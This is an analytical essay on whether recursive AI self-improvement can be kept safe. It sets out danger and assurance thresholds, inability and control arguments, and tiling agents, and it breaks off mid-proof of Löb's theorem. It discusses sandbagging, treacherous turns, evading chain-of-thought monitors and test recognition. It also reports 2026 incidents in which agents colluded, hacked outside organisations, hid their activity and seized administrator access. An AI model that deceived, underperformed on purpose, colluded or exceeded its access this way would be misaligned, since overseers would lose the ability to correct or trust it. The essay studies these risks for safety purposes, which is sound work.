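# Keeping early and late stages of recursive AI self-improvement safe and controllable

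## Self-improving AI and the three-part case for running it safely

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn contribute more to the next ones. For half a century it was mostly a thought experiment. In 2026, the companies that build the most capable models discuss it as a near-term prospect. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged that May. Supporters expect faster progress in science and medicine. The same companies, and many people outside them, warn of systems that nobody could correct or stop.

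There is a simple argument that RSI could still be safe. While the systems are weak, they cannot do serious harm. By the time they are very strong, people will have learned to keep them under control. If the period in between is of manageable length, people can get through it. Stated this loosely, the argument is hard to defend or refute. To assess it, we need definitions of RSI, "weak" and "under control", and of the points that separate the three periods.

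### Good's argument and his proviso

The mathematician I. J. Good (1965) gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Alan Turing had come near this idea in 1951, when he said he expected machines to outstrip people and at some stage take control. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes him in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, and dates Good's own first account of the explosion to 1959.

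"Unquestionably" is too strong. The premises support one better machine, and perhaps a series of them. An explosion also requires the machines to get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee that. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expects a closed loop to stall instead. He argues that without varied input, the systems converge on the same tasks and ideas, much as a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker produces only noise. If he is right, the hardest questions about the safety of self-improvement will never arise.

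Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to a Gizmodo article, people who quote the passage usually leave out both this clause and the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Under Good's condition, people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, so they would have to trust its answer before they could check it. Good did not offer a test of docility there, and much of the present argument about highly capable AI is an attempt to find one.

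### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The word "self" is misleading because no single program has to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a research arrangement that may include AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure, and treats it as recursive when improvements from one cycle increase the capacity to make more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise uses "self" in a purely structural sense. AI can contribute to the loop through better code and designs for the next system, through data, or through a division of labour among many specialised AIs.

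A generation is one turn of the loop, from a model to the successor it helped to build. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (October 2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, compares the sequence to a family. People ask a current AI to create a better one, its child, then ask the child to create a child of its own, and so on. In the mathematical model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a more capable AI makes research more productive, but only part of the potential gain survives the development pipeline, and that part arrives after a delay, as capability in a validated successor. The speed of the whole process therefore depends on how much each generation adds and how long it takes. Zittrain also asks who decides what "better" means. If each AI refines the definition too, descendants a few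 generations on may be quite unlike their ancestors.

The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that the companies disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the term RSI applies. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. According to *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects RSI in a looser sense, with AI systems increasingly helping to improve later ones. RSI in the looser sense has been going on for years, since people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, but it has not begun in Anthropic's sense. The looser sense is the better starting point for discussing safety, because a system may become dangerous well before humans stop taking part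 in development. This report calls the stricter sense fully autonomous RSI, in which AI plans and carries out the building of its successor with little or no human direction.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and works at OpenAI, drew much the same line in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in November 2026. He calls recursion weak when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, or railways carried the materials for further railways. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and build its own successor without people in charge. Ball knows of no historical case of this. Even humans, who pass on knowledge to their children, do not design their children's brains. He distinguishes the two kinds by asking who specifies the tasks. On the public evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI, he sees plenty of weak recursion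 and almost no strong recursion.

"Weak" and "strong" also have an older meaning. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015 to call RSI weak if it optimises performance within a fixed algorithmic framework and strong if it improves the ability to improve. An AI that built its successor alone, by running the old method on more computers, would be strong for Ball and weak for Yampolskiy. Ball's distinction is the useful one for the question of control because it depends on who is in charge.

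In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist and game theorist Vincent Conitzer describes a working group at an event that the safety nonprofit FAR.AI organised in October 2026. Its members soon realised that they had to be clearer about what they meant by RSI, such as whether it counts if people still do some of the steps, or if AI does everything and people only supply hardware and approve proposals. In the latter case, people might stop understanding what they are approving and carry on because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it even harder to resist a superhuman AI arguing about a more capable one.

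So a company whose organisation chart shows weak recursion could have strong recursion in practice. Ball also wants people to keep control of AI development in fact, not only in name. Any claim that people direct RSI is incomplete until it specifies how much they do and at which steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also makes this point.

### Two thresholds and three premises

Two thresholds divide the process into stages. The danger threshold is the level of capability at which a system could cause a catastrophe if it, or someone using it, tried. The assurance threshold is the point at which there are good grounds to rely on a system that has passed the danger threshold. The early stage is everything before the danger threshold, and the transition is the period between the two thresholds.

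The late stage is the part in which AI does most of the research and exceeds its human overseers. It is safe only if the process has reached the assurance threshold. Nothing in these definitions prevents AI from overtaking its overseers while the transition is still going on, and that is precisely the outcome that a safety case has to rule out. The case has three premises:

1. Early systems are too weak: they could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried. This is an inability argument, since it rests on what the systems can do and ignores what they want.
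2. Late systems are controllable: people can understand enough of what a system does to correct, redirect or stop it, and it lets them.
3. The transition can be managed: people can get through it with safeguards that they would not want to depend on for ever.

If all three premises hold, none of the systems in the process causes a catastrophe at any stage. That conclusion is valuable but narrow, since it leaves open, for instance, what happens to employment or which company or country ends up with the most power. The case also depends on all three premises being true, so doubts about them add up. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance and treats them as independent should give the whole case about 73%.

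The premise about early systems claims that RSI begins with systems below the danger threshold and continues with them for some time, and that people can show this. Only the inability of such systems to cause a catastrophe is true by definition, so the premise could be false. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) points out that self-improvement could start in a system that lacks general intelligence but is disproportionately good at writing code. Turchin thought such a system would be extremely dangerous because it could not model people or understand their goals. A dangerous system might therefore surpass people at very little, rather than at everything as Good's machine had to.

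The premise about late systems has a different gap. A system that obeys its operators perfectly is still dangerous if they mean harm, so good grounds for relying on it must also cover the people who use it.

### A worked example

Suppose that a single number could express capability. The scale is arbitrary and so are the values on it. Put the danger threshold D at 60 and the assurance threshold A at 80, and let systems gain v = 10 points a year. The length of the transition is then

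T = (A − D) / v = (80 − 60) / 10 = 2 years.

| Danger threshold | Assurance threshold | Progress per year | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 10 points | 2 years |
| 60 | 80 | 20 points | 1 year |
| 60 | 55 | any | none |
| 60 | out of reach | any | no end |

Doubling the rate of progress halves the length of the transition. If assurance comes first, there is no transition, because people already have good grounds to rely on the systems by the time those systems become dangerous.

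The formula places assurance at a point on the capability scale. That is reasonable if the grounds for reliance come from AI itself, for example because a system at 80 is good enough to help settle whether it is trustworthy. But some of the work may take a fixed time whatever the AI can do. Suppose people need two years of research after systems pass 60. Doubling the rate of progress would then leave the transition at two years, but systems would reach 100 by the end of it instead of 80. Whether faster progress shortens the dangerous period or makes it worse depends on how much of the safety work speeds up along with AI progress.

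Capability may also rise in jumps from one generation to the next. If each generation adds 15 points, a model at 55 has a successor at 70, and nobody has a model at 60 to examine. A rule to stop at the danger threshold would then have to mean stopping at 55, which requires forecasting the next jump as well as measuring the present model.

### What the case takes for granted

The three premises depend on others that the loose version of the argument does not mention. One is that people can tell which stage the process is in. Unlike capability on the imaginary scale, real capability has no single number. Turchin imagines two AIs with about the same average score. One completes ten out of ten tasks of difficulty 100. The other completes nine out of ten at difficulty 110 and fails badly at the tenth. Which is nearer to the danger threshold depends on whether a catastrophe takes reliability or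 one outstanding success, and the average score does not distinguish between the two. Modest gains are also hard to confirm. A chess programmer told Turchin that it takes more than 10,000 games to verify with high confidence that a new version of a program is 1% better. And once an AI surpasses people, few tasks of known difficulty remain to measure it against. These worries were theoretical in 2018, but Kumari reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was saying it had become harder to determine exactly how capable a model is.

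Measuring capability helps locate only the danger threshold. Locating the assurance threshold requires knowing what a system *will* do, which is harder to establish. Anthropic acknowledges that the rare misbehaviour of today's models might compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood, and that people might be unable to build the tools to tell whether this is happening. A developer in that position could believe it had passed the assurance threshold when it had not. This is the worse of the two possible mistakes about the thresholds, because it leads people to drop their safeguards.

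Knowing which stage self-improvement has reached is of little use unless people can also stop the process at a boundary. Speed and unwillingness to stop are both obstacles. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, warned of a burst of capability gains that "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". Zittrain thinks mechanisms for reversing course might exist, but that people might decline to use them because cheap superintelligence would offer advances that were hard to give up.

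Anthropic argues that a pause would not mean much unless several well-resourced, competing companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions and could verify that the others had stopped. It adds that someone would have to decide beforehand what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who judges whether those conditions are met. Conitzer notes that there may be no sharp decision to start RSI, but that people could make it sharp by clearly defining a red line.

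Finally, the case assumes that the assurance threshold can be reached. The example simply assumed a threshold of 80. Perhaps no amount of research would give us good reason to rely on a system much more capable than its overseers. The transition would then never end, and managing it could only mean holding AI below some level indefinitely or accepting the danger. Reaching the threshold once is also not enough. If a system at 80 builds a successor at 90, the grounds for relying on the first must carry over to the second, or new grounds must be found. Good's proviso that the machine be docile must therefore hold for every machine in the series.

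### Bostrom's phases

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had divided the same period into four phases in *Superintelligence* (2014), but to describe how an AI might take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers make a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement and brings about an intelligence explosion. In the covert preparation phase, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes human control if it needs to. In the overt implementation phase, it carries out the plan.

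Bostrom's boundaries depend on what the AI is doing, whereas the danger and assurance thresholds depend on what it could do and what people have grounds to believe about it, so the two schemes do not match. His first boundary resembles the "crossover" in *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier guide in the series, which is the point at which much of the effort that improves the AI comes from the AI itself. The crossover could come before or after the danger threshold. Suppose that in the worked example it doubles the rate of progress. If it comes at 60 or earlier, the transition lasts one year. If it comes at 70, the transition lasts eighteen months, and if it comes at 80, the full two years. People who want time in the transition should therefore care where the crossover falls, whether or not AI ever does all the work.

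Covert preparation is the more serious matter for the three-part case. A process in that phase is by definition still in the transition, but to its overseers it would look like a late stage that was going well, because a capable system would be behaving as asked. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of such outcomes, expects any sufficiently capable AI to act this way. MIRI's *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* describes a system that gives its developers no cause for concern until it is confident that it can succeed. Good behaviour alone would then be poor evidence that the process had reached the assurance threshold. Neither text shows that an AI would have such a plan, but both show that if it did, overseers could not tell the stage from the system's behaviour, which is the most natural way to judge it.

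Bostrom's scheme also depends on a close link between intelligence and power. In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He says brain size grew much more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, yet the earlier growth had no such effect. A supercomputer, he suggests, might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. If Davis is right, the danger threshold may lie well beyond the point where AI outthinks its makers, and the early stage would be longer than Bostrom's phases suggest. That would help the case, but it would not show how to find the threshold.

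### Conitzer's objection

Conitzer doubts an assumption behind all of this, that people know roughly what they are guarding against. At the FAR.AI event, his working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with RSI. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The rest filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from the concrete, such as reducing cyber vulnerabilities, to the abstract, such as a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with the good of humanity. One entry in between, which Conitzer does not think was a joke, was that the AI should not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

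He attributes the spread to the range of outcomes people had in mind, from a supercharged version of present AI to one whose thinking humans could not follow at all. Someone might have good reasons for expecting one of these outcomes and dismissing another, but he is not sure how the argument would go or who has given it much thought. He concludes that there is no clear framework for thinking about what RSI would lead to, and that nobody can assert it is safe while people do not understand the risks.

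One working group is weak evidence about a whole field, but the difficulty it ran into is real and affects the thresholds. People need to know which routes to catastrophe to test for before they can place the danger threshold, and what they want to be assured of before they can recognise assurance. A list drawn up with hacking in mind won't help against a system that acts in ways the people who wrote the list never imagined.

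Conitzer's objection weakens some parts of the case more than others. It applies much more strongly to the claim that late systems will be controllable than to the claim about early systems, because people can test early systems in a laboratory, while nobody has built the late ones or, if he is right, can yet describe them. An inability argument about an existing model needs only an upper limit on what that model can do now, which people can set without predicting what its successors will do. Conitzer also allows that the process might fizzle out, so his objection does not prove that RSI would end badly.

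## Whether early systems can be too weak to be a threat

An inability argument has to set an upper limit on a model's ability to do something specific. A model that could not help anyone make a pathogen may still be able to break into a hospital's network. Even if it can do neither from a chat window, it may do a good deal of harm with a company's administrator passwords. A claim that a model is too weak to be a threat therefore has to specify the threat, how much access the model has, and how many copies are running at once.

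### Access, copies and accomplices

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats capability as only one of several conditions for a catastrophe that an AI causes by itself. Others include how far the AI can act without approval, what it can reach and how long it can keep going. Even fairly limited systems can be hard to control if companies run them on a large scale or connect them to important decisions. The same model may therefore be below the danger threshold in one deployment and above it in another. Anyone who calls a model too weak to be a threat should either name the deployment or show that the claim holds in the worst realistic one.

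The number of copies matters because an attack that nearly always fails may still succeed if enough copies try it. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a thousand and there are a thousand attempts, P is about 63%. Keeping P below 0.1% over the same number of attempts would require p to be no more than about one in a million. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. Copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same place, so later attempts add less than the formula implies, and a clumsy failure may alert the defenders. But copies can also share what they learn and divide the work, which the formula leaves out.

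An AI can usually be dangerous at a lower level of capability when a person misuses it than when it acts alone, because the person needs it only for the steps of an attack he can't do himself. Even a system with very little autonomy can therefore be dangerous. Theft is worse than ordinary misuse because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing requests. The developer also can't withdraw the stolen copy if someone later finds a way to make it more capable.

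### How an inability argument works

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out step by step how a developer could argue that a system is too weak to be dangerous. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which in the paper means something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. To argue inability, the developer must show that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction. If the argument succeeds, it covers misuse and theft as well as anything the AI might do by itself.

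The argument starts with a threat model, in which a red team (people who play the attacker) lists the outcomes to avoid and the strategies the system or its users could use to cause them. In one example, an AI earns money on the internet and copies itself until it has enough resources to be destructive. In another, an AI breaks into its developer's servers and steals the weights of a more powerful AI with bad goals. The second example especially matters for self-improvement because a weak system could do great damage by releasing a strong one.

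Next, the red team works out which capabilities each strategy requires and designs "proxy tasks", which are safe to run and which any system capable of the strategy should be able to do. For the AI that lives off the internet, the system must set up an account on a site for paid online piecework. For a terrorist who wants a bioweapon, the system must correctly answer more than half of a set of related questions. Failing a proxy task is evidence that a system can't carry out the strategy only if the strategy can't be carried out without the skill being tested.

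Showing that a system lacks a dangerous capability is much harder than showing that it has one, which takes only one good demonstration. A system that fails a test might have done far better with a different prompt, or it might be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to train the system on examples of people doing the task, and to count it as unable only if it still fails. They prefer this to training by trial and error, which can reinforce only the successes that the model produces by chance. Even training on examples may miss a capability if there are too few examples, if the system would do the task differently from the people in them, or if it is advanced enough to resist the training. They say that researchers don't yet understand well when the method is reliable.

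Even an honest and thorough test leaves some uncertainty. If a system fails all of 100 independent trials, its true success rate could still be almost 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate is far too high for a model that will run as thousands of copies.

The last step, a margin of safety, is meant to deal with this. Developers also test the system on easier versions of the task. The margin is the gap between the hardest version the system can do and the real attack. It has to cover whatever might happen after the test. For example, users may write better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools), the model may learn in use, or attackers may think of strategies that the red team missed. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had an enormous margin. In recursive self-improvement, the margin also has to cover the jump to the next generation.

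Clymer and colleagues rate this kind of argument as practical and potentially strong, but say it doesn't extend to very capable systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise expects early safety cases to rest on inability and later ones to need other arguments. Developers could next use a control argument, which holds that a system could not cause a catastrophe given the restrictions on it. After that, they would have to argue that the system is trustworthy, and eventually perhaps rely on AI advisers to judge it.

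### Whether skill at research brings skill at harm

The three-part case works only if AI becomes useful for research while it is still bad at dangerous things, and stays that way long enough to matter. Clymer and colleagues doubt that this is possible beyond a certain point. They argue that an AI that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities on their list, such as supporting and copying itself on the internet.

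Unfortunately, much of AI research is programming, and it takes many of the same skills as breaking into computer networks. Both involve reading unfamiliar code, finding out what is wrong with it, writing software that runs on many machines at once, and keeping a long job going when something breaks. A model that becomes excellent at finding faults in training code is therefore unlikely to remain hopeless at finding faults in a web server.

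The skills needed for AI research overlap more with those needed for some threats than for others. Knowledge of pathogens doesn't help train a language model, so a developer could leave it out of the training data, or erase it afterwards and keep checking that it hasn't come back. The overlap is large for hacking and complete for sabotage of AI research, because a system that can improve a training run can also spoil one.

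In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the policy institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that AI agents doing research inside a laboratory have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models. Somebody who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the development of future systems. Because the agent already has this access, it could be dangerous with less skill than the same model would need to break in from outside.

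OpenAI's safety document for its GPT-6.2 models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), describes several ways a model could compromise the safety of later models, in passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model could alter evaluation results, generate unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Such contributions might look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm. This complicates the idea of a danger threshold, because a system could help cause a catastrophe several generations later without being able to cause one itself.

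The best argument that early systems can be too weak to be a threat is that AI skills are very uneven. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), David Rein, who worked inside Anthropic as a red-teamer, found a number of weaknesses that a model could exploit. But he also found frontier models, the most capable of their time, comically bad at key parts of the process, so they could do no meaningful damage for the moment. One weak step can be enough to protect people, but that protection can disappear within one generation of models. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model has a 90% chance of completing each of the first nine but only a 1% chance of completing the tenth. The whole attack then succeeds about 0.4% of the time. If the next model does the tenth step as well as the others, the success rate rises to about 35%, even though the other nine skills haven't changed.

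A developer could also make a system's abilities uneven on purpose. A program that only speeds up calculations on a particular chip, with no language and no internet connection, could become superhuman at its job without being able to threaten anyone. Turchin's worry about narrow systems that are good at writing code doesn't apply to it, because people look at each result and decide whether to use it. This seems to me the most convincing way for the premise to be true, but a narrow tool may help to build a general successor, which then needs its own inability argument. Companies also mostly automate research with general coding agents instead, and the skills of those agents overlap with hacking about as much as they could.

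### What good behaviour in a weak system shows

Most early systems behave well most of the time, but this is little evidence that they are safe. The classic reason is the "treacherous turn" described in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In a covert preparation phase, an AI pretends to share people's goals and behaves just as an AI with good goals would. The turn comes when it becomes too strong for people to correct or switch off. Good behaviour before then is about equally likely whether the AI shares people's goals or only pretends to, so it does little to show which is true.

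Bostrom adds that the AI need not plan any of this. An AI that aims to make people happy might begin by being useful to them because it can't yet make them happy any other way. Later it might find that interfering with their brains works more reliably. Its behavior would change because it had new options, even though its goal stayed the same and it never deceived anyone.

One reply is that the planned version requires a lot from a weak system, which would have to understand its position, see the advantage of waiting and never slip. Before any AI can do all that, others will probably try something foolish and get caught, and people could learn from them. This expectation is reasonable, and the incidents of 2026 support it to some extent. But developers then train the misbehaviour away, and the training may remove only the kind they can see. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*,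 a proposal from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a check on whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

The argument that a system is too weak to be a threat doesn't depend on the system behaving well. But testers still have to measure what the system can do, and it may not cooperate, since failing a test on purpose takes much less skill than passing it.

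A model can sandbag selectively only if it recognises when it is being tested. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI found more signs of this ability in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results on biological tests were mixed. Its scores on some of OpenAI's own tests fell slightly. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Thezvi's best guess is that the model detected the tests and held back, deliberately or not. He may well be wrong, since tests of different skills could also produce mixed results. But his explanation is hard to rule out, so a low score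 is no longer clear evidence that a model is too weak to be a threat.

A model may behave the same way even when it recognises a test, and testers can make their tests harder to recognise. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation that OpenAI based on more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, its coding tool. In it, GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Tests based on real work provide better evidence than invented scenarios, though a model might recognise them too. When the test is for dangerous capabilities, a model can fake a failure but can hardly fake a working attack, so test recognition undermines reassuring results much more than alarming ones.

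### What independent testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides self-replication into the skills an AI would need to copy itself without help, such as obtaining computing power and moving its own weights to another machine, and sets tasks for each. The best models' success rate on these tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that success in them doesn't mean a model could replicate itself under real conditions. As the ten-step example suggests, a model could do well on most of the tasks and still almost never complete the whole sequence. But anyone using these tasks as proxies would have lost a strong inability argument over those two years.

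AISI has also tested whole attack sequences on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result is a better guide to attacks on small, poorly protected organisations than to attacks on a bank.

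METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined what AI agents could do inside the companies that build them, whereas AISI's tests concern what a model could do to others. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust against attempts to find and shut it down.

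This is an inability argument with a small margin, and METR expected the margin to shrink substantially within months. METR discloses that any company could have left the exercise without METR telling the public, that companies could redact private information, and that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but these concessions are more likely to have made the report milder than harsher, so it would be unwise to treat its findings as an upper limit on what the agents could do.

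### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but according to METR's investigation, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* adds that the agents tried to hide what they were doing.

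GPT-6 Astra took no part in that attack, but Yeni Şafak reports a separate incident in which an experimental version of it gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing. Staff did not notice immediately. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

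These incidents show that agents of mid-2026 could break into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack, which rules out arguing that such agents are too weak to pose that particular threat. The agents in the Hugging Face attack also worked together, so running more copies can do more than multiply what one agent does. But the incidents are poor evidence that the agents wanted power, because developers had set them to hacking and they hacked the wrong targets. If METR is right about the motive, the agents at Hugging Face were only trying to understand their own test better.

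The evidence on the treacherous turn is mixed. People discovered the attacks, as one would expect with systems that are not yet good at hiding. But the agents attacked even though they had detected that something was scoring them, so a model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave better in it.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing (confining a model to a closed environment) alone. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools, and it paused some training while it made changes. Clymer and colleagues would call this a control argument. OpenAI would not need these measures if it believed its models were too weak to do harm.

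OpenAI also built a test from the incident. Finance.ua reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, went beyond the permitted target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement if it carries over to real use. However, OpenAI found that Astra could conceal that it was deliberately underperforming in scenarios designed to provoke such behaviour. The company stresses that those tests encouraged the model to evade control, and that it saw no sign of hidden information in the model's ordinary reasoning. Astra's perfect score is good news, but its ability to conceal underperformance makes the score less reassuring.

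### Which came first

OpenAI rates its models in several areas of risk. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "High" means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" that it could open up unprecedented new ones. In July, OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). In August, it said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the coming model. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level, and it repeated the rating when it released the model two days later (OpenAI, 2026).

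The GPT-6.2 models followed on 17 November. In the part of the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement, the first model it has released at that level. GPT-6.2 Sol is rated below High. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same ratings.

| Release in 2026 | Model | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
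|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | below High |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | below High |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | below High |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High |

The Critical rating in cybersecurity came eleven weeks before the High rating in self-improvement. These two levels are not on a common scale, but hacking also came first when only High ratings are compared. A released model was already rated High in cybersecurity in July, four months before any was rated High in self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol also shows that a system can be good at hacking without being equally good at research, whereas the three-part case needs systems that are good at research and bad at hacking.

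These are a company's judgements about its own models, and they show the order of releases, which may differ from the order in which the capabilities first appeared in the laboratory. The self-improvement rating is also based on only a handful of tests, such as finding out why an experiment failed or training a small language model in less time. Thezvi doesn't think these tests give a full picture alone, though he considers them good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

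A High rating is still far from fully autonomous RSI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI still set the priorities and agents rarely did high-level planning. Sarma and colleagues know of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. If GPT-6 Astra was past the danger threshold, the early stage ended while people were still directing the research.

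It is less clear whether the model was past the threshold. OpenAI explains that a model can be rated Critical in two ways, one of which is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Much depends on such systems, so this ability might be enough for a catastrophe, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rightly argues that evidence for one step on the way to disaster doesn't establish the rest. After breaking in, an attacker would still have to use that access to cause damage on a huge scale, faster than people could respond. No public test has shown that a model can do this. Still, nobody can now make a good inability argument for the models most capable in cybersecurity, so their developers have to rely on control or trust whether or not those models have passed the threshold.

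The absence of a catastrophe so far also doesn't settle whether early systems are too weak to be a threat. It is evidence against predictions that models at this level would cause disaster at once. But these models have always had safeguards, and the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses to write working exploits. The record alone doesn't show whether the systems were unable to cause a catastrophe, the safeguards worked, or nobody with access made a serious attempt.

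The track record is also short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If catastrophes happened at random and at a constant rate, 75 days without one would only rule out, at the 95% level, rates higher than about one every 25 days.

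## Whether good behaviour passes from one generation to the next

People directed the development of every model in that short record. In the late stage, each model would be built mainly by the one before it. People might spend months examining the first few models, but they couldn't do that for a tenth generation that arrives a few weeks after the ninth, and they may not be able to judge work more advanced than their own. Control of late systems would then depend on each model passing on whatever made the first ones controllable.

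The argument that good behaviour passes from one generation to the next has the form of a proof by induction. It starts from a first model that is aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers intend and lets them correct it. The inductive step is that if an aligned model builds a successor, the successor is aligned too. Testing the first model, however thoroughly, supports only the starting point. The step can fail even when the parent means well, because it can make mistakes in building the successor. A successor might also copy its parent's behaviour without sharing the goals behind it, which is how a treacherous turn would begin.

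### The Löbian obstacle

How one generation of an AI builds the next is easiest to study in an agent that reasons by proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in their 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. According to its announcement, the paper models self-modification with "tiling" agents, which approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

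Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because if it could work them all out it would have little need for a successor. So it has to argue in general terms that the successor will act only if T proves the action safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that everything the successor does will therefore be safe. But T can't prove the second step, that whatever T proves is true, even though the agent relies on T for all its own decisions.

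The reason is Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states for any system at least as powerful as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Write T ⊢ X for "T proves X", and □X for the same claim expressed inside T. Then

if T ⊢ (□X → X), then T ⊢ X.

A system T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" (written □X → X) only when it can already prove X. The proof assumes that T proves □X → X and uses a sentence C that refers to itself: "If T proves C, then X is true."

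1. If T proves C, then T can also prove that it proves C.
2. C states that X follows from a proof of C, so T can combine the two and prove X. Hence □C → □X.
3. By assumption □X → X, and therefore □C → X.
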